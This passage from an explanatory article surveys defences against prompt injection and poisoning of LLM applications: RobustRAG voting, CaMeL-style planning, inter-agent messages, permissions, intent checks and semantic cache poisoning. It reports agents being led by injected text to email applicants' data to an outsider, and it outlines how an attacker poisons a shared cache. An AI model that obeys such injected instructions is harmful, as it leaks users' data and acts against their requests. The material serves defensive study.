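Xiang and colleagues calculated RobustRAG's *certifiable accuracy*, the share of questions it is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever an attacker puts in one of the ten passages. This was 69 to 71 percent for multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent for short-answer questions. Without an attack, RobustRAG was at most seven percentage points less accurate on these questions than a system that read all the passages together.

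The researchers also tried two actual attacks and counted how often the system gave the attacker's answer. On short-answer questions, it did so 37 to 97 percent of the time when the model read all the passages together, and at most 15 percent of the time with RobustRAG. Separate calls took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long, rather than ten times, because each had only one passage to read. The tests used 100 questions per dataset and older models, such as Llama 2 7B, but the voting argument doesn't depend on the model.

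It does depend on useful, honest passages outnumbering malicious ones. When five of the ten passages were malicious, the guarantee disappeared. In *PoisonArena*, the best attack filled nearly all of the five places, so a vote would have confirmed the attacker's answer. Several attackers who want different answers are less dangerous to a vote than one attacker with the same total number of passages, because they split their votes. A newer method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), combines results from small random subsets of the retrieved texts, but its default test also has only one poisoned text among eight.

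### Planning before reading

Voting doesn't help an agent that has to book something. In the *dual-model* design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. The second model's results go into named variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing what they contain.

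CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, extends this idea. Suppose Carla asks the assistant to book the best-rated repair shop nearby. Before the assistant reads any listings, the planning model writes a short program that searches for shops, has the second model pick one, and books it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check each tool call against security policies. Ben's listing can't add a step that sends him Carla's address, because the program is already written.

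Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that even with the plan, untrusted text can determine which branch of the program runs. If Carla's program closes her request when no shop is open, a listing with false opening hours could make the program close it.

Damianakis and Psounis note that CaMeL also assumes the user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. If the retailer gave the planning model all three customers' requests at once, Ben's order would count as part of the trusted request, so each customer needs a separate plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the policies also check each call separately, so a series of permitted calls could still do something the retailer doesn't want.

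*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new tests of CaMeL with and without the policies. On the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded without the policies. Every attack failed when the policies were on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. In two of the attacks that succeeded, the user had asked the agent to carry out the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a loop that turned each instruction into a tool call, so the file's text still determined what the agent did. The survey by Wang and colleagues found that most defences can't support tasks like this, in which the right action depends on what the text says.

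Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with CaMeL but no additional policies. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and the applicant database contained an order to email the details to an outsider. The coordinating agent never showed this text to its own planning model. But it put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications, which treated the whole message as its user's instruction and sent the email. The weakness is the same as in merging sentences, because one agent's untrusted data became another's instructions.

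Their solution gives every message between agents two parts, an instruction that can't contain anything from a tool's output and a set of variables that the receiving planner can't read. In tests on five models with 949 injected tasks each, agents carried out the attacker's task an average of 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero percent with the two-part messages. Most of the reduction came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, so the test can't show how much these defenses would help it against stronger attacks.

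On a set of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The two-part messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The rate drops partly because the planner has to write a program for data it hasn't seen.

### Permissions that the model cannot change

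The retailer should also limit what each tool call can do. When the assistant works for Ben, the program can attach Ben's account to every call, and the order database can reject any request for Carla's records. This works even if Ben convinces the model that he is an administrator, because the database checks the attached account, not his message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for a booking assistant, which should have the same access as the person using it.

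Paul and Nandy enforced a similar limit in the software that all tool calls pass through. The software gave each agent access only to the tools for its role, and none of the attempts to exceed those permissions succeeded. Separate model calls make such checks easier for the retailer, because in a batch one model call serves three accounts, and the program would have to rely on the model to identify the customer for each tool call. In a group chat, the program should identify the account from the platform's user ID, since a changed display name was enough to fool the agent Ash.

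Permissions can't stop an attack that uses the victim's own rights. Carla is allowed to book a repair at Ben's shop, so if Ben's rule makes the agent choose his shop for her, the booking passes every check on her account.

Checking an action's purpose can catch some of these cases. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a second model compare each proposed tool call with the user's request. This model receives a short summary of earlier steps but no raw text from outside sources. The share of attacks that led to an unauthorised tool call fell to 0.65 percent, and usefulness fell by an average of 1.45 percent. Ying and colleagues tested only fixed, hand-written attacks. If Carla had asked for any nearby shop, a booking with Ben would also match her request and could pass the check.

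None of these controls protects the content of a summary or a ranking. A program that summarises reviews is allowed to read them, write a paragraph and show it to shoppers, and it takes the same actions when the paragraph says that the phone is useless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. A fixed plan stops text in the calendar from changing the recipient, but not from changing the message. *The LLMbda Calculus* discusses a similar case, in which an agent with CaMeL quoted hotel reviews word for word and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. The paper concludes that tracking where data flows can't settle such cases, since the user had asked for information from the reviews.

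### When the task is a comparison

Some comparisons are possible even when each party's text is read separately. For a tool that ranks job applicants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each résumé to a separate model, which either scores it or fills in fixed fields such as years of experience. Code then sorts the applicants and can explain the result by filling in a template, for example by subtracting one applicant's years of experience from another's.

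In this design, an applicant's hidden text can't lower a competitor's score, but it can still raise the applicant's own, as the hidden instructions in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* did. If five applicants all do this, they may all get full marks, and then the ranking won't help the employer choose between them. The employer can check some fields against other records, but no such record exists for "good at explaining things".

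Other comparisons require a model to read both texts together. The retailer might want to know whether two customers are describing the same fault, or whether one review answers another's complaint. Fixed fields work only if someone knows in advance which details matter. An agent that helps a group agree on a plan has the same problem, because it must consider each person's reasons in light of the others'.

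The retailer can still limit how many shops' descriptions go into one input. To rank ten shops, a program could compare them two at a time, which takes 45 model calls. Ben's text would be in nine of them. If he won all nine by cheating, he would come first, but the other 36 comparisons would still decide the order of his competitors. With all ten descriptions in one input, he could affect the whole ranking. In a two-shop comparison, Ben's text could still attack the other shop, and the other shop's text could attack him.

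### When customers share stored answers

Ben's text can reach Carla even if every call is separate and every permission is correct. Some services use a *semantic cache*, which stores customers' questions with the model's answers. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the service returns the stored answer without running the model. Prompt caching reuses only the processing of identical text at the start of the input, and the model still writes a new answer.

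Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* how an attacker can exploit this. In the retailer's case, Ben would send a question about cracked screens that also gets the model to recommend his shop. The cache would store the question and the answer. Ben would then ask an ordinary question about cracked screens to check that the cache returns his answer. When Carla asked where to get her screen fixed, she would get the same answer. If Ben planted a refusal instead, she would get no help.

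The cache decides whether two questions match by comparing embeddings of the whole questions. In GPTCache, the largest open-source version, a second model then checks the best candidates and by default accepts those that score at least 0.8. Ben therefore needs a question that these models score as close to Carla's, although a person could see that it asks for something else. Wu and colleagues got the cache to return the attacker's answer in 88 percent of cases with GPTCache, and in 82, 89 and 87 percent with Amazon's, Microsoft's and Alibaba's services, respectively. They didn't know which embedding models the three companies used.

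A short storage time makes the attack harder to maintain. Alibaba's service deletes entries after ten seconds by default, so Ben would have to plant his answer about 8,600 times a day to keep it there. But an attacker may not need it there all the time, since a planted answer to a popular question can reach many people in a few seconds.

Existing detectors performed poorly against these attacks. A new detector from Wu and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms. The retailer could instead keep a separate cache for each customer, but this would save little because one person rarely asks the same thing twice. It could also fill a common cache only with answers to questions its own staff have written, so that customers could read from the cache but nothing Ben typed would enter it.
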